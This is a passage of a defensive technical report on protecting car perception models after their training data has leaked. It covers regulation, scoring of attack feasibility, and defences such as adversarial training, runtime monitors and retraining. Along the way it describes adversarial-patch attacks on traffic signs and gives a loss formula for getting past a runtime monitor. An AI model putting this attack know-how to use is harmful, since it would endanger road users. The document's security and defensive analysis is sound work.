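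In June 2024, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted separate considerations on AI in road vehicles. They recommend validating AI systems before deployment and resuming certification when an update significantly changes a certified function, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. They don't bind vehicle makers, but if they became rules, they could affect how quickly a maker may replace a poisoned model.

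### Attack-potential points in ISO/SAE 21434

The regulation requires a risk assessment but doesn't prescribe a method. Vehicle makers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. UNECE mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what approval staff should know about. *Automotive Cyber Security*, published by the German car industry association VDA, says the standard defines requirements relevant to the regulation. The standard covers the vehicle and its components. Engineers may consider back-end servers, but the servers themselves are outside its scope, as is most of the learning pipeline.

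The standard's threat analysis and risk assessment rates how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is. An annex offers a points scheme for rating feasibility, in which more points mean a harder attack. The scheme is adapted from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
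| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke tools 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

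An attacker who wants a car to read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h could train a surrogate model, print a patch and stick it on the sign. An assessor might judge that this takes a month (4 points), proficient skills (3), moderate access to the sign (4) and an ordinary computer and printer (0), which makes 11 points before counting knowledge. The table shows how the result changes with the knowledge the attacker needs. The last column uses an example matrix from the standard, in which risk runs from 1 to 5, and assumes that the misread sign could kill somebody.

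| Knowledge needed | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11 | High | 5 |
| Restricted | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Confidential | 18 | Medium | 4 |
| Strictly confidential | 22 | Low | 3 |

If an attack requires the training database and the assessor rates the database as strictly confidential, that rating alone lowers the attack's feasibility from high to low. But the standard reserves this rating for knowledge that only a few individuals have, under very tight control. Knowledge shared with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement is rated as restricted. BMW may share its recordings with suppliers and other car makers, so a database handled this way scores 3 points, and the attack's feasibility is still medium. A coverage table that only five safety engineers can open might qualify as strictly confidential and score 11.

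The total is also sensitive to small changes in other factors. If the sign stands on a quiet road and access is easy, the attack scores 8 points before knowledge is counted, and adding 3 points for restricted data still leaves its feasibility rated high. If the attacker needs five weeks instead of four, the attack moves into the six-month band and its score rises by 13 points, more than the strictest level of secrecy adds. The Common Criteria method gives only 7 points for up to two months, so part of this jump comes from the coarser bands in the car standard.

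### What the transfer evidence says about those points

The knowledge score measures the knowledge an attack requires, and the patch attack might not require the database. In the RAND test, an attacker without the training data did almost as much damage as one who had it. An assessor should therefore rate at least two attack paths, one with a copied database and one with public recordings. The standard suggests using the most feasible path when several lead to the same harm. If public recordings are good enough, the attacker needs no secret knowledge, and the attack's feasibility is high however well the maker guards its data.

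The tests on production cars are the best argument for giving some credit for secrecy. Attacks prepared from public data rarely succeeded in those tests, so public data may not be enough to attack most of those cars. But if the cars resisted because of their sign memory or image processing, they would still resist after a leak, and it would be wrong to credit secrecy for the protection.

A maker can settle the question for its own car by comparing a patch prepared from its database with one prepared from public recordings. If only the patch from the database works, secrecy is preventing a real attack, and the maker should count points for it according to how strictly the database is guarded. If both patches work, the maker should count no points for secrecy. If neither works, the maker should record what stopped them, since that protection doesn't depend on secrecy.

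For attacks on gaps in the data, an assessor can measure the value of secrecy by the extra time an attacker needs without the data. In the invented search for weak conditions, an attacker without the data needed about 200 test drives, and one who had read it needed about 11. At ten drives a day, the searches take 20 days and two days, which score 4 points and 1 point under the scheme. Secrecy therefore adds 3 points, fewer than the 7 the scheme gives for confidential knowledge. It would add many more if the longer search took over a month, or if repeated tests were likely to get the attacker caught.

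The evidence therefore doesn't justify 11 points as a default. Inflating the score because the data is secret also lowers the attack's risk rating, which makes authorities less likely to test that attack. UNECE requires them to test vehicles by sampling and to focus on risks that the maker rated high. The maker must also keep its assessment current, so if the database leaks, the knowledge score drops to 0 and a risk of 3 can become a risk of 5, even though the cars on the road haven't changed.

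*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes another way to rate the likelihood of an attack, with four levels based on how concrete the research on it is. The levels range from theory without a particular application to a vulnerability that somebody has exploited in practice. An attack prepared from a car maker's stolen database would rank low on this scale, because there is no public example of one. The scale is useful for deciding which attacks to test first, but a low rank is weak evidence of safety, since such a theft could go unreported.

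### Dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is voluntary guidance. It covers training data far more thoroughly than either cybersecurity document, with an entire clause on data. According to its introduction, the uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for the document to set detailed requirements for an acceptable level of risk. Makers instead argue, with evidence, that their particular system is safe.

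Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties that a dataset should have under this specification: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means that no information leaks between the training and test sets, and temporality covers ageing data. They add that an application may need others. Confidentiality isn't among the nine, and they leave the security of datasets, including access control, encryption and threat modelling, to future research.

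The specification's contents list supports their account. The clause on data has headings for safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, but none for security. ISO's table of related publications includes the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but not the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. The text may still mention security somewhere, but a manufacturer could complete every step in the headings without considering theft.

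Abbaspour and colleagues define integrity more narrowly than is usual in information security, as controls against data corruption or processing errors. One of their examples of explicit evidence is TensorFlow Data Validation, which checks whether entries are present and have the expected type and range. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit would pass this check, since "speed limit" is a permitted label. An audit of label accuracy might find the error, but would miss a clean-label attack.

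The specification's approach also produces documents that could help an attacker. In one example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset requirement limits annotated pedestrians to those who are no more than 70 per cent hidden, and test cases at 69.9, 70.0 and 70.1 per cent check the boundary. An attacker could use this requirement, like the labelling rules, to work out which pedestrians the model has rarely been trained on, but engineers need such precise limits to verify the data.

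Because safety and security have separate standards, it is easy to overlook the risk from attackers who know the training data. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, argues that safety and security are more closely linked in AI systems, which are exposed to their environment and process all of its inputs. A maker could connect the two for training data by adding confidentiality to its own list of dataset properties and using that list in its cybersecurity risk assessment.

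### ISO/IEC 27001, TISAX and duties on the company

ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, covers the confidentiality that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. It is voluntary, and companies can have an auditor certify that they meet it. A company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to the information there, and chooses controls from a list of 93. These cover classification, access rights, suppliers, cloud services, deletion and the prevention of data leaks. The standard doesn't single out training data, but a maker can include it. A certificate applies only to the parts of the business that were included, so one for a contractor's head office doesn't cover its labelling centre.

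In the car industry, many customers also require TISAX, an audit scheme run by the ENX Association and based on a questionnaire from the VDA. A supplier can be audited for handling confidential or strictly confidential information, and the stricter category involves an on-site inspection. The supplier then shares the result with its customers so that they don't each have to audit it. TISAX has no legal force of its own, but a supplier may lose the contract without it. The audit checks how the company protects information in general, and may not reveal that a harmless-looking labelling assignment shows what the current model gets wrong.

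Contracts can fill that gap. VDA recommends an agreement between car makers and suppliers that divides up the cybersecurity work. The maker can extend it to datasets by naming the people who may see them, banning subcontracting and setting a deadline for deletion. The agreement should also require the supplier to report changes to labels, because BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, considers poisoning more likely where data or pre-trained models come from outside sources.

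European law also places duties on companies directly. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires medium-sized and large firms in several sectors, including vehicle manufacturing, to manage risks to their networks and data. This includes risks to confidentiality, so the directive covers a training database on a manufacturer's servers whether or not it contains personal data. The measures must be proportionate, but the choice of encryption or access rules is left largely to the firm. The General Data Protection Regulation adds duties to protect recordings of identifiable people. It offers little protection for a list of weather conditions missing from the training data, because the list contains no information about people.

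### Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most explicit legal rules on training data, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. Providers must document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, and identify gaps that could prevent compliance. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. In the 2024 text, Article 10 is mainly about data quality, and its specific rules on access concern sensitive personal data that a provider uses to correct bias.

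Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and "confidentiality attacks". Cybersecurity under the article therefore includes preventing attackers from extracting training data from the model. It is less clear whether "confidentiality attacks" also covers a break-in to the server that holds the data, since the article is about the resilience of the finished system.

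Documentation under the EU AI Act, like the requirements written for ISO/PAS 8800, can reveal a system's weaknesses to an attacker. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) works through the example of a vehicle system that detects attacks. The paper suggests recording the data's sources, collection conditions and known limitations. An intruder could exploit a recorded limitation such as limited coverage of rare timing attacks.

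Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to certain products, including cars and aircraft. Separate approval laws already regulate these products in detail, so lawmakers told the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws. The requirements in Articles 10 and 15 can therefore come to apply to a vehicle's perception model through a future change to the type-approval rules. Until then, a carmaker doesn't violate the Act by training that model on a badly documented database, though it may still violate the approval rules. The exemption covers only the product, so a system that a car company uses to select job applicants, for example, can still be high-risk under the Act.

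An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists by purpose, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law. Neither date is a deadline for a car's perception model to comply with Articles 10 and 15.

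### Aircraft, medical devices and industrial plants

Aviation authorities have tied data security to safety more directly. In March 2024, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance for machine learning that assists or works with humans. Developers should describe the conditions the system has to handle, collect data to match, record the data's origin and check that the data hasn't been corrupted. They should also identify information-security risks to the system and its datasets that could affect safety. That objective covers theft if the stolen data would help someone attack the aircraft. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal to turn its AI guidance into formal specifications. Separate EU rules, Part-IS, already require aviation organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety. They have applied to aircraft designers and manufacturers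 since October 2025.

In the United States, makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet have had to submit cybersecurity plans since 2023. The law doesn't address training data separately, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The guidance recommends that makers describe how they collected, labelled and stored their data and kept the test data independent. It lists poisoning, evasion, model inversion and data leakage among the threats. It also recommends telling users about the data behind a device, so that a doctor can judge whether it suits a particular patient. An attacker could use the same description to find gaps in the data, but hiding from doctors which patients are missing would also be dangerous. Car makers face a similar trade-off when they tell drivers that a function may fail in snow.

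For industrial plants, the US agency CISA and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The guidance warns that engineering data, such as network diagrams, is valuable to attackers, and it recommends that operators agree with suppliers on how they may store and use operational data. An outsider can photograph road signs from the street but can't collect a similar sample of a plant's own measurements. Keeping those measurements secret may therefore hinder an attacker more than keeping road-sign pictures secret would, although the experiments on image models don't measure this.

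| Sector | Status | Quality and tampering | Secrecy of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, UN approval rules | Binding where applied | No rules specific to training data | Only as vehicle-related data on servers |
| Cars, ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Detailed dataset properties | No heading on security |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Duties from December 2027 or August 2028, indirect for cars and aircraft | Articles 10 and 15 | "Confidentiality attacks" in Article 15 |
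| Aircraft, EASA | Guidance of 2024, formal proposal of 2025 | Origin, coverage, labels, corruption | Security risks to datasets that affect safety |
| Medical devices, FDA | Draft guidance of January 2025 | Collection, labelling, independence, poisoning | Data leakage and model inversion |
| Industrial plants, CISA and partners | Advice of December 2025 | Data quality and tampering | Operational data and supplier contracts |

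The NSA's advice on AI data security applies across all of these sectors, but it too is voluntary.

### Audit requirements from BSI, TÜViT and ZF

In a presentation, Germany's BSI (2023) described important automotive regulations as largely lacking features specific to AI. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), had already proposed 50 requirements to add to them. They work for an authority (BSI), an auditor (the testing company TÜViT) and a manufacturer (the car supplier ZF), so the proposal reflects all three perspectives. They selected the parts of existing safety and security standards that were relevant to AI and rewrote them for neural networks.

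Each requirement has a recommendation for each of four levels of risk, which are based on how often a hazard could arise, how well people could control it and how badly they could be hurt. The paper explains three requirements in detail and highly recommends them at every level. Training, test and evaluation data must be independent of each other, and an auditor can check this from the maker's records. Engineers must explain the model's decisions so that somebody can compare what the model learned with what the engineers intended. The system's error must also stay within an allowed limit under the worst conditions, which can include bad weather and adversarial attacks.

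Alagarswamy and colleagues tried the three requirements on a system that recognises traffic signs. They acknowledge that adapting the worst-case requirement to another use takes major effort, because someone has to define the worst case. If the definition assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the car has to withstand that attacker even if the data is no longer secret. A test that assumes an attacker with only public pictures depends on the data staying secret as much as the 11 points do.

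These three requirements don't cover theft of the database, and privacy was outside the project's scope. The full list is in the project report, BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022). According to B2B Cyber Security, a follow-up project was to develop concrete test criteria. In January 2025, BSI submitted its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to the UNECE working party on automated and connected vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the document on the agenda under AI in vehicles. Being on the agenda gives the document no legal force, but the working party prepares changes to Regulation 155.

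BSI's work also covers AI outside cars. According to heise online's *Data quality*, it published a catalogue for assuring the quality of training data, which concentrates on documentation and data management. The security consultancy usd describes another BSI draft, A5, which contains general criteria for auditing AI systems and follows the method BSI already uses for cloud services. A maker could use either to prepare for an audit, but would still have to write its own test for an attacker who has read the training data.

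## Designing a system that stays safe after its data has leaked

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how computer security adopted this principle and quotes Claude Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system being used." Cryptographers keep only the key secret. A car that met the same standard would stay safe even if an attacker had a full copy of its training database.

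### Keys and databases

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, generally on the condition that it is easy to replace after a leak and that an attacker cannot learn anything about it by querying the system.

A training database meets neither condition. A computer can generate a new key in well under a second, but *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) mentions a collection of 10,015 pictures of skin lesions that took 20 years to assemble. A car maker can collect data faster, but will keep using most of its old recordings. If it adds 10 per cent more data after a leak, the thief still has 91 per cent of the training data. Attackers can also learn something about the data from the model through membership inference,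 and anyone can collect similar data by photographing road signs.

A stolen list of gaps is easier to make worthless, because the maker can close the gaps, though this may take months.

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a defence whose only secret is a key. They assumed the attacker knows the model's architecture, has the training and test data, and can observe the outputs.

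*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has since put a key-based defence into Gmail. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify an attached file's type and choose a malware scanner for it. Google had published the model Gmail used, and an attacker could mislead it 90 per cent of the time by changing 13 bytes of a file. The researchers trained a new model on files scrambled with a secret key. When they simulated a well-resourced attacker using 512 surrogate models trained with other keys, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time.

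This defence would be hard to apply to camera images. Scrambling a picture disrupts the relationships between neighbouring pixels that vision models rely on, and Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method works for harder tasks. Every car would also have to store the key, and someone with administrator rights might read it. Replacing the key would mean retraining the model, because it learned from inputs scrambled with the old one.

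### Secrecy as one layer

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder, because the attacker first has to find out how it works. They object to making secrecy the main protection. For training data, secrecy helps most against an attacker who has only one chance or is looking for gaps specific to one maker. It also gives the maker time to find those gaps first.

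However, a car may stay on the road for 15 years. If the chance of a leak were 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one leak in that time would be

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

A carmaker might not notice that its training data has leaked, so it should guard the data but test the car as if an attacker already had the data.

Testing against a well-informed attacker is useful even if no such attacker ever appears. Carlini and colleagues note that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, but they also point out that searching for the worst case can expose failures that random testing misses. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the failure.

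### Adversarial training

Adversarial training should make a model harder to mislead even for an attacker who knows all its data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

min over w of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y, w) ]

For each training picture x with label y, the inner step searches for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, usually by projected gradient descent. The outer step adjusts the parameters w to lower the loss on the changed pictures, averaged over the data (E). If the inner search takes ten rounds, training needs roughly eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

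The model also becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones. The last column below includes only models that could be compared with exactly the same architecture trained without adversarial training.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost to adversarial training |
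|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model does much better than average, with 93.6 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and 75.3 per cent under attack. Researchers are still making progress. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a 4.99 per cent gain in robust accuracy for one small network, again with a modest loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

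Suppose cars pass a million speed-limit signs, ten of which somebody has altered. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered signs by one percentage point causes about 10,000 extra misreadings and prevents at most ten. The comparison is rough, because a car can correct many accidental errors using the next picture and an attacker chooses a place where an error is dangerous, but it explains why a carmaker might hesitate to use the defence.

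The protection also depends on ε. When Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training on Magika, attacks that changed more bytes than the model had seen in training succeeded almost every time. Training against changes of 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 per cent, and training against 15 bytes lowered it to below 90. A printed patch is a far larger change than the faint ones in Bunzel's table, so the maker would have to train on patches to protect against them.

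A hardened model can also look safer than it is. According to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), adversarial training often leaves a model with gradients that don't help the attacker, but an attack computed on another model still works. A thief can train that other model on the stolen data, and hardening that model too may further improve his attack. The maker should therefore also test the system with attacks computed on other models.

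### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, whatever the attacker knows. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and this answer has a probability of at least p, it can't change within the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

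where Φ⁻¹ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99 per cent, R is about 1.16, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their three colour values by 0.5 has a size of about 17, some fifteen times the radius. A useful proof about stickers would have to limit their area instead.

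Shan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified defences worked only for small changes and did not scale to larger networks. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, so if the model already misreads the clean sign, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer.

### Sensors and maps

A second source of information helps if it doesn't fail together with the first. The chance that an attack misleads both is

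P(both) = P(camera) × P(second source, given that the camera is wrong)

Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian from the camera 20 per cent of the time, and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, misses 1 per cent of pedestrians. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the pedestrian 0.2 per cent of the time. But if the attacker finds an object that also misleads the LiDAR in half the cases where it misleads the camera, both sensors miss the pedestrian 10 per cent of the time.

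Gupta and Passerone describe attacks of this kind. One patch hid people from visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time. Another attack sent the LiDAR false signals consistent with the camera image, and its developers tested it on five models that combine the two sensors.

Leaked data can reveal another shared weakness. If the maker trained its camera and LiDAR models on labels from the same annotators, both may have learned to ignore mostly hidden pedestrians. A rule that stops the car for any solid object in its path, whatever its class, doesn't depend on those labels.

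Radar and LiDAR can't normally read the printed number on a speed-limit sign, so a map is the more useful check. But the map may be out of date at roadworks, and if the maker built it from sign readings by its own cars, it may repeat those cars' mistakes. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) cites Tesla's driver assistance as a design without radar or LiDAR. Such a car has to rely more on maps and on comparing camera images over time.

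### How many detections to require

If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once, it is hard to hide a real sign from the car but easy to fool it with a forged one. The maker can require several detections instead. The table extends the earlier example of an approach divided into five stretches. In each stretch, a forged sign works 20 per cent of the time and a patch hides a real sign 80 per cent of the time.

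| Stretches in which the car must detect the sign | Forged sign accepted | Real sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 74% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 94% |

No single rule protects against both attacks, so the maker should choose a rule according to the harm each mistake would cause. Missing a stop sign is usually more dangerous than stopping for a false one, so one detection may be enough for the car to start slowing down. The car can wait for three detections before accepting a higher speed limit. The calculation treats the stretches as independent, so it overstates how well the stricter rules protect against a forgery that works equally well at every distance.

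### Limits on a wrong reading

According to Abrecht and colleagues, a model's error becomes a hazard only if it makes the vehicle behave dangerously. If a model mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

The maker can limit what a single model's output may trigger. For example, a sign reading alone might be enough to lower the car's speed, but raising it above the limit on the map would need confirmation. Even slowing down needs limits, because a forged 30 km/h sign on a motorway could otherwise cause dangerous braking. The car could slow gently and warn the driver, and brake hard only for an obstacle that a second source confirms.

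These limits are harder to apply if one network turns camera pictures directly into steering and speed commands, because there may be no separate sign reading to check. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe this design as a trend. With such a design, the maker has to limit the final commands, for example by having a simpler program reject a turn that would take the car off the road.

### Monitors and attackers who know them

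A runtime monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. A simple version uses the network's features h(x), the list of numbers it computes from a picture, and measures the distance to the nearest training picture:

d(x) = min over i of ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖

If d exceeds a threshold T, the monitor raises an alarm and the car can hand control to the driver or slow down. At 30 pictures a second, even a low error rate produces many false alarms, so T has to be fairly high and the car should react only to repeated alarms.

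An attacker with the training data can rebuild the monitor on his surrogate. To make the model choose a wrong class t without an alarm, he minimises

ℓ(x + δ, t, ŵ) + λ max(0, d(x + δ) − T)

The second term penalises any input far enough from the training data to set off the monitor, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If the attacker doesn't know T, he can estimate it from the distances between the stolen pictures.

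Attacks adapted to a defence have often succeeded. Shan and colleagues mention one technique that bypassed four attack detectors and a study that broke all 13 defences it examined. Carlini and colleagues therefore think that testing a defence with attacks that ignore it is of very limited use. Most of this evidence comes from changes to digital images. Attacking with a printed patch should be harder, because the patch has to mislead the model and get past the monitor at every distance, but a carmaker would have to test this on its own car.

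The maker could respond by making the monitor less predictable. It could compare inputs with recordings made after the leak and replace those recordings with each update, which is much easier than replacing the training database. An attacker with similar pictures could still approximate the new monitor. Nasr and colleagues set a more modest goal for defences, which is to make attacking the model difficult enough that it is no longer the weakest part of the system.

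Monitors are more promising against an attacker who stages something rare, such as an overturned bus, because they detect the strangeness he relies on. They help less with weaknesses that come from labelling. If the training pictures contain many half-hidden pedestrians without boxes, a new picture of one resembles the training data, and the monitor is unlikely to flag it.

### The first weeks after a leak

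The maker must first find out what the thief took. Access logs show which files an account opened, but if the logs are incomplete, the maker should assume the thief has everything the account could read. The maker also needs to know which version the thief has, and whether the files include labels, test scenes or the coverage table. A list of current errors calls for a more urgent response than raw video of daytime traffic.

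Next, a red team should attack the deployed model using the stolen files. The team trains ordinary and hardened surrogate models on the files, prints adversarial patches, and tries the patches on a test car with all its other protections switched on. It also reads the labelling rules and searches for rare conditions, as the thief would. The maker can then rank the weaknesses by how often each one makes the car fail, how badly someone could be hurt, and how easily an attacker could stage the situation.

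Coverage analysis shows which recordings would close the exposed gaps, but some can only be made in certain seasons. If a leak in May reveals that the database has almost no cyclists in snow, the maker may have to record on another continent, use synthetic pictures for now or wait until winter.

The maker can restrict the affected function until the new model is ready, as after a poisoning attack. The car might still display speed limits but stop adjusting its speed to them, or automated driving might be unavailable in snow. The restriction reveals to other attackers where the weakness is, but it also removes the behaviour they would exploit. Abrecht and colleagues note that ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving functions, requires makers to monitor vehicles in operation for new risks. The same monitoring could reveal an attack, for instance if many cars suddenly misread one sign.

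### Prepared attacks and retrained models

Retraining doesn't reliably stop an attack that has already been prepared. Shan and colleagues computed attacks on leaked image classifiers, then tried them on new versions trained from scratch. The new versions had the same architecture and main data but different additional pictures. The attacks worked 97.2 per cent of the time on the leaked versions and 86.6 per cent on the new ones.

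Nasr and colleagues found a larger drop when they retrained Magika with a different random start. The success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes fell from 90 to 35 per cent, but it rose close to the original rate when the attacker computed the changes on several surrogates at once.

Results for printed patches are mixed:

- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches carried over between versions of the same detector series.
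- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that patches computed on two detectors also degraded detectors the attacker had not used.
- In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), traffic-sign patches succeeded on other networks up to 74 per cent of the time, but carried over poorly to one of the four networks tested.
- *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a patch was practically useful only against the model it was made for.

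The last result compares different models, but a maker's update may keep the same architecture and most of the old data, so the result offers less reassurance about updates. None of these experiments began with a stolen training database, so they don't show how well a maker would recover from such a leak.

Shan and colleagues added a filter that runs each input through both the leaked model and the new one. An attack computed on the leaked model fits that model better, so the filter raises an alarm if

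ℓ(new model) − ℓ(leaked model) ≥ T

Both losses use the class that the new model chose. After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean inputs. It kept the attacks' success rate at or below 20 per cent through about seven to ten leaks. Seven attacks designed to get around the filter typically reduced that number of leaks by less than one. After seven leaks, however, processing one ImageNet picture took 91 milliseconds instead of 13. A camera delivering 30 pictures a second allows only 33 milliseconds for each, unless several processors share the work.

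The filter also relies on the attacker having no more than a tenth of the training data. An attacker with the whole database could train many models of their own and compute an attack that doesn't fit the leaked model unusually well. If only the data leaked, there is no leaked model to compare with.

The maker can add the red team's patches to the training data. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), every detector retrained this way resisted the first generation of patches better than the ordinary detector did. An attacker can compute a new patch against the improved detector, so the maker has to repeat the process.

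An update can also bring old weaknesses back. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that a new model can be more robust on average and still fail on attacks that its predecessor resisted. It proposes training that penalises these new failures. The maker should in any case keep all known attacks and run them against every new version before release.

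### Openness and controlled audits

Public datasets and outside tests help people find faults the maker missed. Hall and colleagues point out that hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and that publishing it can teach other designers to avoid it. They also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open software is safer only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly.

In the Gmail case, publishing Magika made the attack easier because Gmail used the same parameters, but it also let researchers find the problem and help fix it. Google can keep the public version available because Gmail now runs a different model with a secret key. Similarly, a car maker could publish its test methods and a sample of its recordings and keep the rest private.

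Security researchers commonly use coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and publish it after the developer has had time to fix it. Gaps in training data may need a longer delay than software bugs, because collecting the missing data, such as winter recordings, and retraining a model can take months. The researchers and the developer should still agree on a publication date, or the developer could postpone publication indefinitely.

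Controlled access lets auditors see more than the public can without giving them a copy of the data. They could work on isolated computers at the maker's site, where they could search the full database and labelling rules and train surrogate models. They should choose the scenes themselves and bring tests the maker hasn't seen, because otherwise the maker could steer them away from the system's weak points. The maker would log their searches and check that the results they take away contain no recordings or usable patches.

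Such an audit carries its own risk because auditors can remember a gap without copying a file, so only a few people should see the complete list. Auditors also need the right to publish an unfavourable result. They could report how often attackers with full knowledge of the data succeeded, on which functions and under what general conditions, and withhold the exact pattern until the maker has fixed the fault or restricted the function.
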